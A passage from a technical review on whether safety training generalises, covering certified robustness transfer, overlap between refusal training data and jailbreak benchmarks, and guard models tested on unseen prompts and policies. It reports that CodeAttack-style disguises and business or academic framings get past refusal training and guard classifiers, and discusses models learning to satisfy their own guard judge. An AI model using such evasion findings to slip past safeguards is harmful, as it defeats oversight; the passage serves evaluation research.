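Transfer in the other direction is weaker. Jiang and colleagues tested networks certified for geometric changes against ℓ<sub>p</sub> perturbations, using the smaller CIFAR-10 radii. A network trained on rotations of up to 10° achieved 1.6% certified accuracy on ℓ<sub>∞</sub>. One trained on a mixture of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness achieved 33.2%, a little over half of what ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training achieves. All three geometric networks are listed with the same scores on ℓ<sub>2</sub> (22.8%) and ℓ<sub>1</sub> (38.0%). Different networks would be unlikely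 to produce identical scores, so the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> figures are probably more trustworthy.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a small test on text, applying their training to the internal representations of BERT, a language model, on a sentiment task. They then attacked the model by swapping words. Accuracy under one such attack was 16.8% after ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training and 28.4% after Scratch. Verifying a model of this size was infeasible, so the results measure resistance to two particular attacks and don't guarantee resistance to others.

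### Attacks the defender didn't foresee

Researchers had already found this pattern using attacks instead of proofs. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a test built from six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on. One limits the ℓ<sub>1</sub> size of the change. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG compression, or add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern, each adjusted to harm the classifier as much as possible.

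The scoring accounts for some attacks being harder to resist than others. Kang and colleagues trained networks directly on each attack and recorded the best accuracy they could reach. A defence's score is its accuracy under the attack, summed over six attack strengths, divided by the sum of those best accuracies and multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means that the defence is half as accurate as networks trained on that attack.

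They then trained networks against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks of increasing size on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The transfer ratios below follow from their scores, with the ordinary network as the baseline:

| Size of ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack in training (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score on ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks | Transfer ratio |
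|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 | – |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 0.22 |

Up to size 4, both scores rise together. Between sizes 8 and 32, the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> score rises from 82.6 to 88.1 while the mean score on the unforeseen attacks falls from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who tested only on ℓ<sub>∞</sub> would choose one of the largest sizes and get a network that is worse on average against the unforeseen attacks. Clean accuracy also falls, which lowers every score, but it falls by only 11%, while the unforeseen score falls by 25%. These results seem to show overlap at the smaller sizes and specification overfitting at the larger ones.

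Training on ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks transferred better. The best such network averaged 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks, with a transfer ratio of 0.51, though one of the six tests, ℓ<sub>1</sub>, is closely related to ℓ<sub>2</sub>. Training on ℓ<sub>∞</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> together took twice the computing and raised the average only to 50.9. Jiang and colleagues' more encouraging results for combined training may be partly due to their choice of tests, or to the difference between resisting attacks and being provably robust.

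AugMix is an alternative that trains without attacks, using images altered by random mixtures of simple edits. It raised the unforeseen score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2. This is much less robustness than ℓ<sub>2</sub> training provides, but clean accuracy rose slightly instead of falling as usual.

The strength of the held-out attack can also change the conclusion. Kang and colleagues found that an ℓ<sub>2</sub>-trained network seemed to resist small image warps but failed against large ones. For this reason, their earlier paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), recommends testing over a wide range of perturbation sizes. It also reports that training against one kind of perturbation can reduce robustness to another. The certified results on CIFAR-10 fit the advice about sizes, since ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training looked excellent on ℓ<sub>2</sub>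 at a radius of 0.25 and poor at 0.5.

### Holding out a whole logical property

All the image tests above apply different kinds of change to an image and check whether the label stays the same. A more demanding experiment would train a network on some rules about its behaviour and verify it against different ones. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks seem ideal for this because they come with ten formal properties, but there appears to be no published study of this kind.

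Existing work on these networks tends to train and test on the same properties. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) counts a network as safe only if it satisfies every property that applies to it, and 36 of the original 45 networks do not. A training method called ART made all 45 safe but lowered accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points. Since ART trains networks to satisfy the specifications, this result doesn't show whether they would satisfy a rule outside them.

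Repairing a single property comes closer to testing transfer. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes retraining 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2, which covers distant, much slower intruders and which most of the original networks violated. The evaluation compares each repaired network with the original on more than 24 million inputs. This would reveal general damage, but it doesn't establish whether the repaired networks satisfy the other nine properties. Verifying those properties before and after the repair would test transfer.

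Kessler and colleagues' drone study also has most of what is needed to answer this question. It includes networks trained on individual properties, but reports each network's result only on the property it was trained on. Testing every network on every property would provide the missing results.

The nearest available evidence comes from Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers to keep the right label under small pixel changes, one with a heavier penalty for failures. They then verified a different property, that any mistakes should be mild. Each pair of classes has a distance *d*(*i*, *j*) based on a dictionary of word meanings, so that a cat is closer to a dog than to a truck. For an image of class *i*, the property requires:

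Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *d*(*i*, *j*) *P*(*j* | *x*) ≤ 0.23

Here *P*(*j* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to class *j*, and the limit must hold for every small change to the image. The classifier with the heavier penalty stayed within the limit on 93.5% of test images and the other on 84.3%, with similar ordinary accuracy. Neither property implies the other. A network could keep the right label at 51% while giving the remaining 49% to an unrelated class, or it could confuse cats with dogs and still stay within the limit. But the two properties are closely related. There is also no ordinary network for comparison, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated.

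Qin and colleagues also trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum, penalizing predictions that violated a law of physics by adding energy. It satisfied the energy rule on 64% of test points, compared with 35% for a network trained without the penalty. This improvement is unsurprising because the network was trained to follow the rule. When both networks predicted 200 steps ahead, the one trained with the penalty also followed the true motion much more closely, and its predicted pendulum eventually came to rest, as a real one does. The example is a single trajectory, but it shows training on a rule improving performance on the task the rule was meant to help with.

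An ACAS Xu experiment would need to choose its held-out properties carefully. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) notes that published results from an earlier verification tool covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, but properties 5 to 10 on only one. The first four are therefore the natural candidates for holding out. Holding out only one of properties 1 and 2 would be an easy test, because both concern the same encounters. Properties 3 and 4 both concern an intruder straight ahead.

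A better design would train on one pair of properties and verify the other. Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" from being the top choice, while properties 1 and 2 stop the network from rating it too badly. A network trained on properties 3 and 4 could satisfy them by never advising "clear of conflict", but this could make it do worse on properties 1 and 2.

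## How do refusal training data and refusal benchmarks overlap, and what does that do to scores?

A certified network's loss contains the tested property as a formula, whereas in refusal training the property is whatever several thousand example prompts have in common. Finding out what refusal training shares with a test therefore requires tracing where the prompts came from and which models judged the answers.

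### A small family of prompts

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, many of them near-copies, comes from a 2023 paper on automated attacks by Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues. Zou and Wang also co-wrote HarmBench, released in 2024. JailbreakBench, released the same year, contains 100 harmful requests, some taken from AdvBench and HarmBench and the rest original.

WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix form a second branch. Their papers appeared in June 2024, share six authors, and use the same technique for turning plain requests into jailbreaks. The WildGuardMix paper also introduced WildGuard, a guard classifier that later studies often use as a judge.

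A project can also use the same benchmark at several stages. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their internal processing breaks down when they start to produce a harmful answer. They chose their settings using HarmBench's validation cases, tested the models on HarmBench, and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier, checking its results by hand. Using separate validation cases is good practice, but they still used HarmBench to help choose the model, so it doesn't count as a held-out specification.

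Over-refusal tests also end up in training data. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit-breaker models to keep behaving normally on a set of prompts that included XSTest, which other researchers use to measure over-refusal. *HARC* later scored a circuit-breaker model on XSTest. If that model was trained with the original recipe, its training data included the test. The scores show no obvious benefit, since over-refusal fell from 9.1% to 5.7% on one base model and rose from 10.9% to 11.3% on the other.

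Overlapping benchmarks can make a result look better confirmed than it is. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) describes a way to protect a model's refusals during further training. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 70.5% of the time on AdvBench, 69.0% on DirectHarm4 and 75.0% on JailbreakBench. With the paper's method, the rates were 2.0% or lower. The paper treats the agreement between the three benchmarks as a sign that the model itself changed and that the result isn't an artefact of one test. A difference this large is unlikely to come from one list of prompts, but the three results aren't independent, because JailbreakBench includes requests from AdvBench.

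### Training data, test data and judge in three papers

Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) used its guard classifier, Qwen3Guard, to train a small chat model to be safer. The table lists this work alongside Gupta and colleagues' jailbreak training and *HARC*, which trains a model to connect its internal recognition of harm with refusal.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Qwen | *HARC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak training set | Circuit-breaker training set |
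| Judge used in training | WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, by majority | Qwen3Guard-4B | None, as the refusals came with the prompts |
| Test prompts | WildJailbreak test split, WildGuardMix, ClearHarm | WildJailbreak test split | JailbreakBench, disguised in four ways |
| Judge used in the test | The same three | Qwen3-235B, and separately WildGuard | GPT-4o |

Gupta and colleagues' three test sets allow a rough comparison between a test that shares its source with the training prompts and two that don't. The most useful figures come from a version of their training that alternates hard jailbreaks with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, because this limits over-refusal. They also trained control models on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, and the last gives refusals of harmless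 lookalikes from WildGuardMix:

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | ClearHarm | Lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 20.2 |
| | Control | 13.6 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 24.2 |
| | Jailbreaks and lookalikes | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 20.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| | Control | 15.7 | 8.2 | 16.6 | 26.8 |
| | Jailbreaks and lookalikes | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 72.5 |

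Compared with the control, which is the better baseline, training the 8B model removed 63% of the successful attacks on WildJailbreak, which shares a source with the training data, and 42% on WildGuardMix. Comparing with the starting model instead makes the advantage of a shared source look larger, with reductions of 56% and 9%. On the 3B model, training removed 78% of successful attacks on both benchmarks relative to the control, so the shared source showed no advantage.

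The shared source may have inflated the 8B result a little, but there's no sign that it inflated the 3B one. Both models refused far more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones than the controls did, so a general tendency to refuse could explain much of the improvement in every column. The shared judges are another reason for caution.

Qwen took more care over the judge. In its experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each WildJailbreak prompt, and the team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. Qwen3Guard then supplied the reward. When safety was the only goal, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, so a second version also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. To avoid rewarding a model for gaming its own guard, Qwen tested with two other judges. These are the percentages of answers each judged unsafe, before and after the second version of the training:

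| Mode | WildGuard | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 35.3 → 1.9 | 52.5 → 13.5 |
| Reasoning first | 41.0 → 2.6 | 56.2 → 16.6 |

Unsafe answers have almost disappeared according to WildGuard, but about one in seven remains according to Qwen3-235B, or one in six when the model reasons first.

Suppose Qwen3-235B flags every answer that WildGuard flags, plus some others. After training, those others fell from 17.2% to 11.6% of the total in direct mode, and from 15.2% to 14.0% in reasoning mode. On this assumption, training removed about 94% of the answers that both judges flag, but of those that only Qwen3-235B flags, it removed only a third in direct mode and 8% in reasoning mode.

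This pattern could mean that the model learned to avoid the faults guard classifiers detect but kept the others, or that Qwen3-235B rejects borderline answers that Qwen3Guard's policy allows. Reading a sample of the disputed answers would help settle which. The two judges are also not fully independent, because an earlier version of Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. That makes it more surprising that they disagree so much.

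### What a text filter removes

Developers usually respond to worries about overlap by decontaminating the training data, which means removing training prompts that resemble test prompts. The simplest filters compare text. For example, a filter might calculate what share of a test prompt's three-word sequences also occur in a training prompt, and delete the training prompt if that share passes a threshold.

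Imagine a cinema's chatbot that must not give away endings. One test prompt reads "Tell me how the detective film ends before I watch it tonight." It has ten three-word sequences. Here are three candidate training prompts:

| Training prompt | Sequences shared | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me how the detective film ends before I see it tonight. | 7 of 10 | Decline |
| Who turns out to be the murderer? I've got tickets for Friday. | 0 of 10 | Decline |
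| Tell me how the detective film was made before I watch it tonight. | 7 of 10 | Answer |

A filter with a threshold of one half deletes the first prompt, as it should. It keeps the second, which shares only the word "the" with the test prompt but makes the same request. A chatbot trained on thousands of prompts like the second has been trained extensively on the tested property, yet the developer can truthfully report that no test item appeared in training.

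The filter also deletes the third prompt, which the chatbot should answer. Prompts like this teach the chatbot to distinguish requests it should answer from those it should refuse, so losing many of them would make over-refusal worse.

A filter that compares meaning would catch the second prompt. But the looser its definition of "similar", the more training examples of the tested property it removes, until the developer is no longer training on that property at all. The test is then held out, and the chatbot may well fail it. Most developers want a chatbot that handles every harm they can think of, so they have good reason to stop well short of this.

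In *HARC*, the team verified that no test prompt appeared in the two training sets. But the method also uses 300 AdvBench prompts to locate the internal directions that represent harm and refusal, and the loss is built on those directions. JailbreakBench contains requests from AdvBench, so some test requests could still have influenced the training despite this check. The effect is probably small, because the method averages over all 300 prompts.

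### New categories and new disguises

The circuit-breaker paper contains a rare test of refusals across harm categories. Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. They then attacked every model with requests from all six categories and averaged the results over the same six attacks. The results form the same kind of cross-specification table for refusals that researchers have built for certified networks.

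Each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. In other categories, robustness depended largely on how close the test category was to the training data. Training on a broad category, "harmful and illegal activities", helped more with other categories than training on a narrow one, cybercrime. We would expect this from property overlap, though a broad category may help simply because it already contains examples of the others.

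Zou and colleagues emphasise a different kind of generalisation, to attacks that did not appear in training. Their method cut the average success rate of such attacks on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%. The kinds of harm were mostly familiar, so the result is good evidence about new attacks that seek known harms, but much weaker evidence about new harms.

Even new disguises can defeat plain refusal training. As a baseline, *HARC* trained two models on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then tested them on JailbreakBench requests put through four automated disguises. The figures are success rates in per cent:

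| Disguise | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen-2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0 | 4.7 | 74.8 | 15.7 |
| PAP | 65.5 | 3.7 | 72.8 | 27.5 |
| DeepInception | 24.5 | 9.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 |
| CodeAttack | 35.0 | 45.5 | 41.7 | 50.5 |

A developer who tested only the first three would report a huge improvement. On CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, both models did somewhat worse. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests and each figure comes from a single training run, so the declines may be due to chance, but there was clearly no improvement like that on the other three.

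*HARC* examined the models' internal states for an explanation. When a request arrived as code, the model's internal state resembled its state for harmless requests. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful, so it can do little about harmful requests the model doesn't recognise as such. HARC's own method has the same weakness. On Llama, it cut the success rate of the other three disguises to 6% or less, but CodeAttack still succeeded 29% of the time.

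### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten guard models on public prompts and new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 percentage points. The study suggests that the guard models' training data may have included the public prompts, and recommends judging such models mainly by how well they generalise.

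Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through would score well on harmless prompts, so it would score higher on the public set even if it had never seen any of the prompts.

The last two columns give corrected estimates of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The estimates come from subtracting the harmless prompts from the published results, assuming that each guard's published accuracy on all harmless prompts was the same in both sets. Because the new set has only ten harmless prompts, this assumption can shift the final column by about 7 points at most.

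| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84 | 38 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 34 | 25 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap shrinks to about 3 points. The model missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's gap stays at around 60 points, so the mix of prompts can't explain it.

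The correction also makes a small gap look less impressive. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. A guard that flagged prompts at random would also have no gap between the sets. Granite-Guardian did catch more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but in 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, sometimes producing the content it was meant to block.

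Contamination could explain why scores dropped most for the guards that did best on public prompts. But the new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. More than half are framed as academic research or corporate business, and they avoid openly harmful words. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 97% on the business prompts and 77% on the research prompts.

The guards' error rates varied widely across public prompts, though. They made errors on 9% to 28% of JailbreakBench's plainly worded requests, depending on the category, and on 57% of a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. Exposure alone therefore doesn't make a prompt easy, and the prompt's form evidently matters a great deal.

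The Qwen team generated harmful training prompts category by category and told the generator to include particular keywords, such as the names of explosives. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a request to make something dangerous with "How to make a cake". Even if no test prompts leaked, a guard trained this way learns to detect the dangerous object and would perform poorly when a prompt never names it.

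Some of the labels are also debatable. In one published example, the writer of the prompt claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. Either a fraudster or an honest contractor might send that message, so a guard that allows it hasn't clearly made a mistake. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for prompts whose harmfulness depends on the context, and scoring it against a two-way label means counting each of those prompts as either harmful or harmless.

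The 145 new prompts cover only a few framings, chosen because they seemed likely to work, so another set of new prompts could produce a much smaller gap. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since the study puts the margin of error on the new prompts at about 8 points either way, far less than Qwen3Guard's drop.

Separating familiarity from framing would take four sets of prompts:

| | Blunt wording | Professional framing |
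|---|---|---|
| Requests from public benchmarks | Tested | Missing |
| Requests written for the study | Ten prompts | Tested |

If guards do badly on public requests put in a professional framing, the framing is the cause, whereas if they do badly on new requests in blunt wording, they have probably memorised the public ones or learned their quirks. The study includes only ten new requests that ask directly for dangerous help, which is too few to tell. Until both cases are tested properly, the most likely explanation is that these guards learned what public harmful prompts usually look like, whether or not they also memorised individual ones.

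### A detector that scored zero

*GuardNet* reports an even steeper fall for protectai-v2, from an F1 of 1.000 to 0.000, and interprets it as evidence of memorisation. The first score comes from only 50 prompts. A language model generated them, and the paper acknowledges that they may repeat known attacks. The second score comes from JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

A detector that catches no harmful requests gets an F1 of zero, even if its underlying scores tend to rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Here protectai-v2 flagged almost no prompts of either kind, but its scores still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is poor, but better than an F1 of zero suggests.

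The paper reports using the threshold that gave each detector the highest F1. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667, since it catches every harmful prompt and half its flags are correct. A full search over thresholds would therefore give at least 0.667. This detector scored 0.000, so the search must have left out the lowest thresholds or not been applied to it. GuardNet's own 0.714 is only 0.047 higher than flagging everything. It is fairer to compare how well the detectors rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and GuardNet leads 75% to 60% on that measure.

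The change of task, from prompt injection to plainly worded harmful requests, could explain most of the drop. To test for memorisation, researchers would need injection attacks written after the detector's release and unlike the public ones. If protectai-v2 caught those, its perfect score would be much less likely to come from memorisation.

### The same model with a different test or judge

Scores can also change a lot from one benchmark to another without any retraining. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and asked each one 1,840 unsafe questions from four sources. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent. The model and the judge were the same, so a researcher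 using only one of these benchmarks would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

Even the choice of questions can depend on a judge model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues built the BeaverTails-Intent set by asking GPT-4o which prompts had harmful intent. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 78.

They then compared two judges on models trained to follow general instructions. Llama Guard 3 checks for harmful content, while the SORRY-Bench judge checks whether the model complied. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, harmful answers became rarer as training went on, but compliance rose overall. This can happen because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe general information. A paper that reported only one of these measures would be misleading.

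Sometimes the judge labels harmless answers as unsafe. Training on multiple-choice questions left some models answering every question with a single letter, even the safety questions, and Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe. One such model, Qwen-3-4B, had become useless for conversation, but its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% before the training to 48.7% after it.

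Two measures in the same table can also conflict. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's method, the attack success rate on AdvBench is 0.9%. Another column, which appears to give the share of answers with the worst possible harm score, lists 21% for the same test. Some answers may open with a refusal and then comply, or the harm judge may mark some refusals as harmful. Either way, the 0.9% alone doesn't show how safe the answers were.

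Guard classifiers have a setting that does much the same thing. Qwen3Guard can count its "controversial" label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from Aegis, a safety dataset with a strict policy, the 8B version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is more permissive, its F1 is 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

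The headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better-scoring mode for each benchmark. Using one mode throughout gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly below the 87.0 of an older competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. Qwen argues, reasonably, that the benchmarks follow different policies and that users can pick the mode that fits their own policy. But users would have to choose a mode in advance, without the test results that were used to choose the modes for the average.

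## Can models apply safety policies that were absent from training?

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes let users choose between two policies. Other models take the policy as part of the prompt, so users can write their own. This also allows a cleaner test, because researchers can train a model on some policies and test it on others, just as they hold out images or prompts.

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a publisher that serves Arab and Islamic regions and has a policy ruling out alcohol. A user asks for a story about someone who opens a bar. One model, given the policy and five sample answers, wrote about a cosy place serving cold beer and wine. That story would have been fine for a publisher with no rule on alcohol. A model trained with the paper's method, CoSAlign, wrote about a woman named Amira who serves juice, coffee and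 tea.

A model learns to use the policy only if the correct answers in its training data depend on the policy. If every request about bars came with a ban on alcohol, the model could learn to avoid alcohol and ignore the policy text. Developers therefore pair the same request with policies that require different answers. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images, with 1,908 groups that each pair one image with a policy that blocks it and another that allows it.

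### Holding out three kinds of risk

CoSAlign builds its training data from about 40,000 prompts and a list of eight kinds of risk, such as violence and privacy violations:

1. A GPT-4 classifier labels each prompt with the risks it invites.
2. Each prompt gets four policies, which differ in how many of those risks they allow. Ten hand-written templates turn a list of allowed risks into a policy text.
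3. GPT-4o and a copy of it with its refusals trained away write several answers.
4. GPT-4o lists the risks in each answer. An answer gets a penalty of 0.1 for each allowed risk, 3 for each barred one, and 1 if it doesn't address the request.
5. The model learns to imitate answers that contain no barred risk, and then to prefer them to answers with higher penalties.

Suppose a user asks for a fight scene. A violent answer gets a penalty of 0.1 if the policy allows violence and 3 if it doesn't, while a refusal gets 1 either way. The violent answer therefore has the lower penalty only when the policy allows violence.

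Zhang and colleagues held out weapons, drugs and sexual content. Their test has eight policies with 400 prompts each. Five policies allow no risks or a combination of familiar ones, and three allow a held-out risk. The score multiplies an answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if it obeys the policy and −1 if it doesn't, so a refusal scores zero. The last two columns give percentages of all answers to prompts under the unseen policies:

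| Model | Score, seen policies | Score, unseen policies | Helpful, obeys unseen policy | Helpful, breaks unseen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, policy in prompt | 0.182 | 0.091 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| The same, with five sample answers | 0.217 | 0.141 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| The same model after CoSAlign | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o, policy in prompt | 0.264 | 0.212 | 28.7 | 1.8 |
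| GPT-4o after CoSAlign's imitation stage | 0.361 | 0.288 | 50.8 | 16.5 |

Llama gained 0.226 on seen policies and 0.202 on unseen ones, a transfer ratio of 0.89. The ratio is 0.80 when measured against the version with five sample answers, and 0.78 for GPT-4o. These ratios are higher than most of those for certified networks and behavioural test suites.

Most of the gain came from answering more often. Under unseen policies, training raised Llama's helpful answers from 17.6% to 50.8% of all responses, and about 16% of those helpful answers broke the policy both before and after. Training did more than remove refusals, because a version of Llama with its refusals trained away broke the policy in 75% of its helpful answers. But violations still rose from 2.9% to 8.0% of all responses, which would matter to an operator concerned mainly with violations.

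The unseen policies were also not very different from the seen ones. Zhang and colleagues built both from the same list of risks and similar templates, and GPT-4o used the same instructions to identify risks in answers during training and testing. An unseen policy has "drugs" where a training policy had "violence", and Llama had already been trained on text about drugs.

A second test, CoSApien, has more distinctive policies. Specialists in attacking AI systems helped write its five policies and 200 prompts independently of CoSAlign. One policy, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. One person graded all the answers, and CoSAlign scored 0.597, against 0.363 for a model given the policy and five sample answers. But the comparison model was a different version of Llama, so some of the gap may have existed before CoSAlign training.

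### Inventing new rules for training

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a model to score other models' answers under a given policy. To make it use the policy, they had a reasoning model write two rules for each training conversation, one that the conversation breaks and one that permits it. Adding or removing such rules changes the correct label for the same conversation. They also trained the scoring model on pairs of stricter and more lenient versions of a rule.

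They kept CoSApien out of training, along with DynaBench, a set of conversations with user-defined policies. The table gives F1 scores:

| Model | BeaverTails (trained) | WildGuardMix (trained) | CoSApien (held out) | DynaBench (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 0.762 | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Trained without the invented rules | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.815 | 0.692 |
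| Trained with them | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.758 |

The invented rules made almost no difference on the two familiar datasets, so a developer who tested only on familiar policies would have had no reason to include them. On the held-out policies, they raised F1 by 0.131 and 0.066, and the transfer ratio is 0.82 with them, compared with −0.22 without. Small differences on DynaBench mean little because some comparison scores come from its original paper, which may have used a different set-up.

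The training data did not include the tested policies as whole documents, but it may have included some of their individual rules. It contains 260,000 examples with invented rules. The paper's example of a subtype of violence is "severed body parts", which CoSApien's game developer also bans. Comparing the invented rules with the tested ones by meaning would show how often they overlap.

In the paper's final experiment, Jiang and colleagues used their model as the reward model to train a chatbot, Mistral-7B, on the CoSApien policies. The training used 1,024 prompts per policy, written to resemble CoSApien's own. The researchers then tested the chatbot on the same policies, which were absent from the reward model's training but not from the chatbot's.

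### Training the policy into the model

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how to train a model to behave as if a policy were in its prompt. A strong language model is given the policy document and writes requests that would violate it. One copy of the target model has the policy in its prompt and acts as the teacher. Another copy answers the requests without the policy and learns to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities.

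Every policy tested was therefore also used in training. The paper reports that the method generalises to medicine, law and finance, but its training included a policy from each field. The results show that the procedure works on several policies, which is useful to a developer with a new policy, but they don't show that a model trained on one policy can apply another. Training a model on the medical policy and testing it on the legal one would address that question.

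The training policy for medicine adapts the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics, and MedSafetyBench, one of the tests, bases its definition of medical safety on the same principles. The average harmfulness of answers on that test fell from 1.75 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5.

One of PolicyAlign's baselines is better evidence about unseen policies, since it puts the policy in the prompt without training the model on it. With a general safety policy, this cut the average success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks by 39% to 69% across the three main models. It also caused over-refusal. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, fell from 92.0% to 68.8%. After PolicyAlign training, the rate was 90.0%, and fewer attacks succeeded than with the policy in the prompt.

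### New formats and new policies

A guard can fail on a new benchmark because the policy or the input format is unfamiliar. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these cases. A test is "schema-unseen" if the guard has trained on the same broad kind of input, such as records of an AI agent's actions, but in another format. It is "policy-unseen" if the right verdict depends on an externally supplied policy that the main training data didn't include. A third label, "content-unseen", covers new subject areas and new kinds of violation.

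UniGuard-0.6B is a small guard model designed to be less sensitive to format. It was trained on 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, rewritten as conversations, agent records and records of several agents working together. It learned to classify these versions and to represent versions of the same case similarly when they have the same label. The training also discouraged misplaced confidence. The main training data did not include varying policies.

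They tested it on three benchmarks. ATBench contains agent records in an unseen format, while PolicyGuardBench pairs agent records with policies and DynaBench pairs conversations with policies. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

| Guard | Designed for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
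| AgentDoG-4B | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations by agents | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | User-defined policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

Each specialist scores higher than the other specialists on the benchmark closest to its purpose. PolicyGuard-4B shows this pattern most strongly, scoring 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench and 7.1 on ATBench, although it does well on DynaBench. DynaGuard-4B was built to read arbitrary policies but scores 28 points below PolicyGuard-4B when the policies apply to agent records. A guard that can apply new policies to conversations may therefore still fail to apply new policies to other formats.

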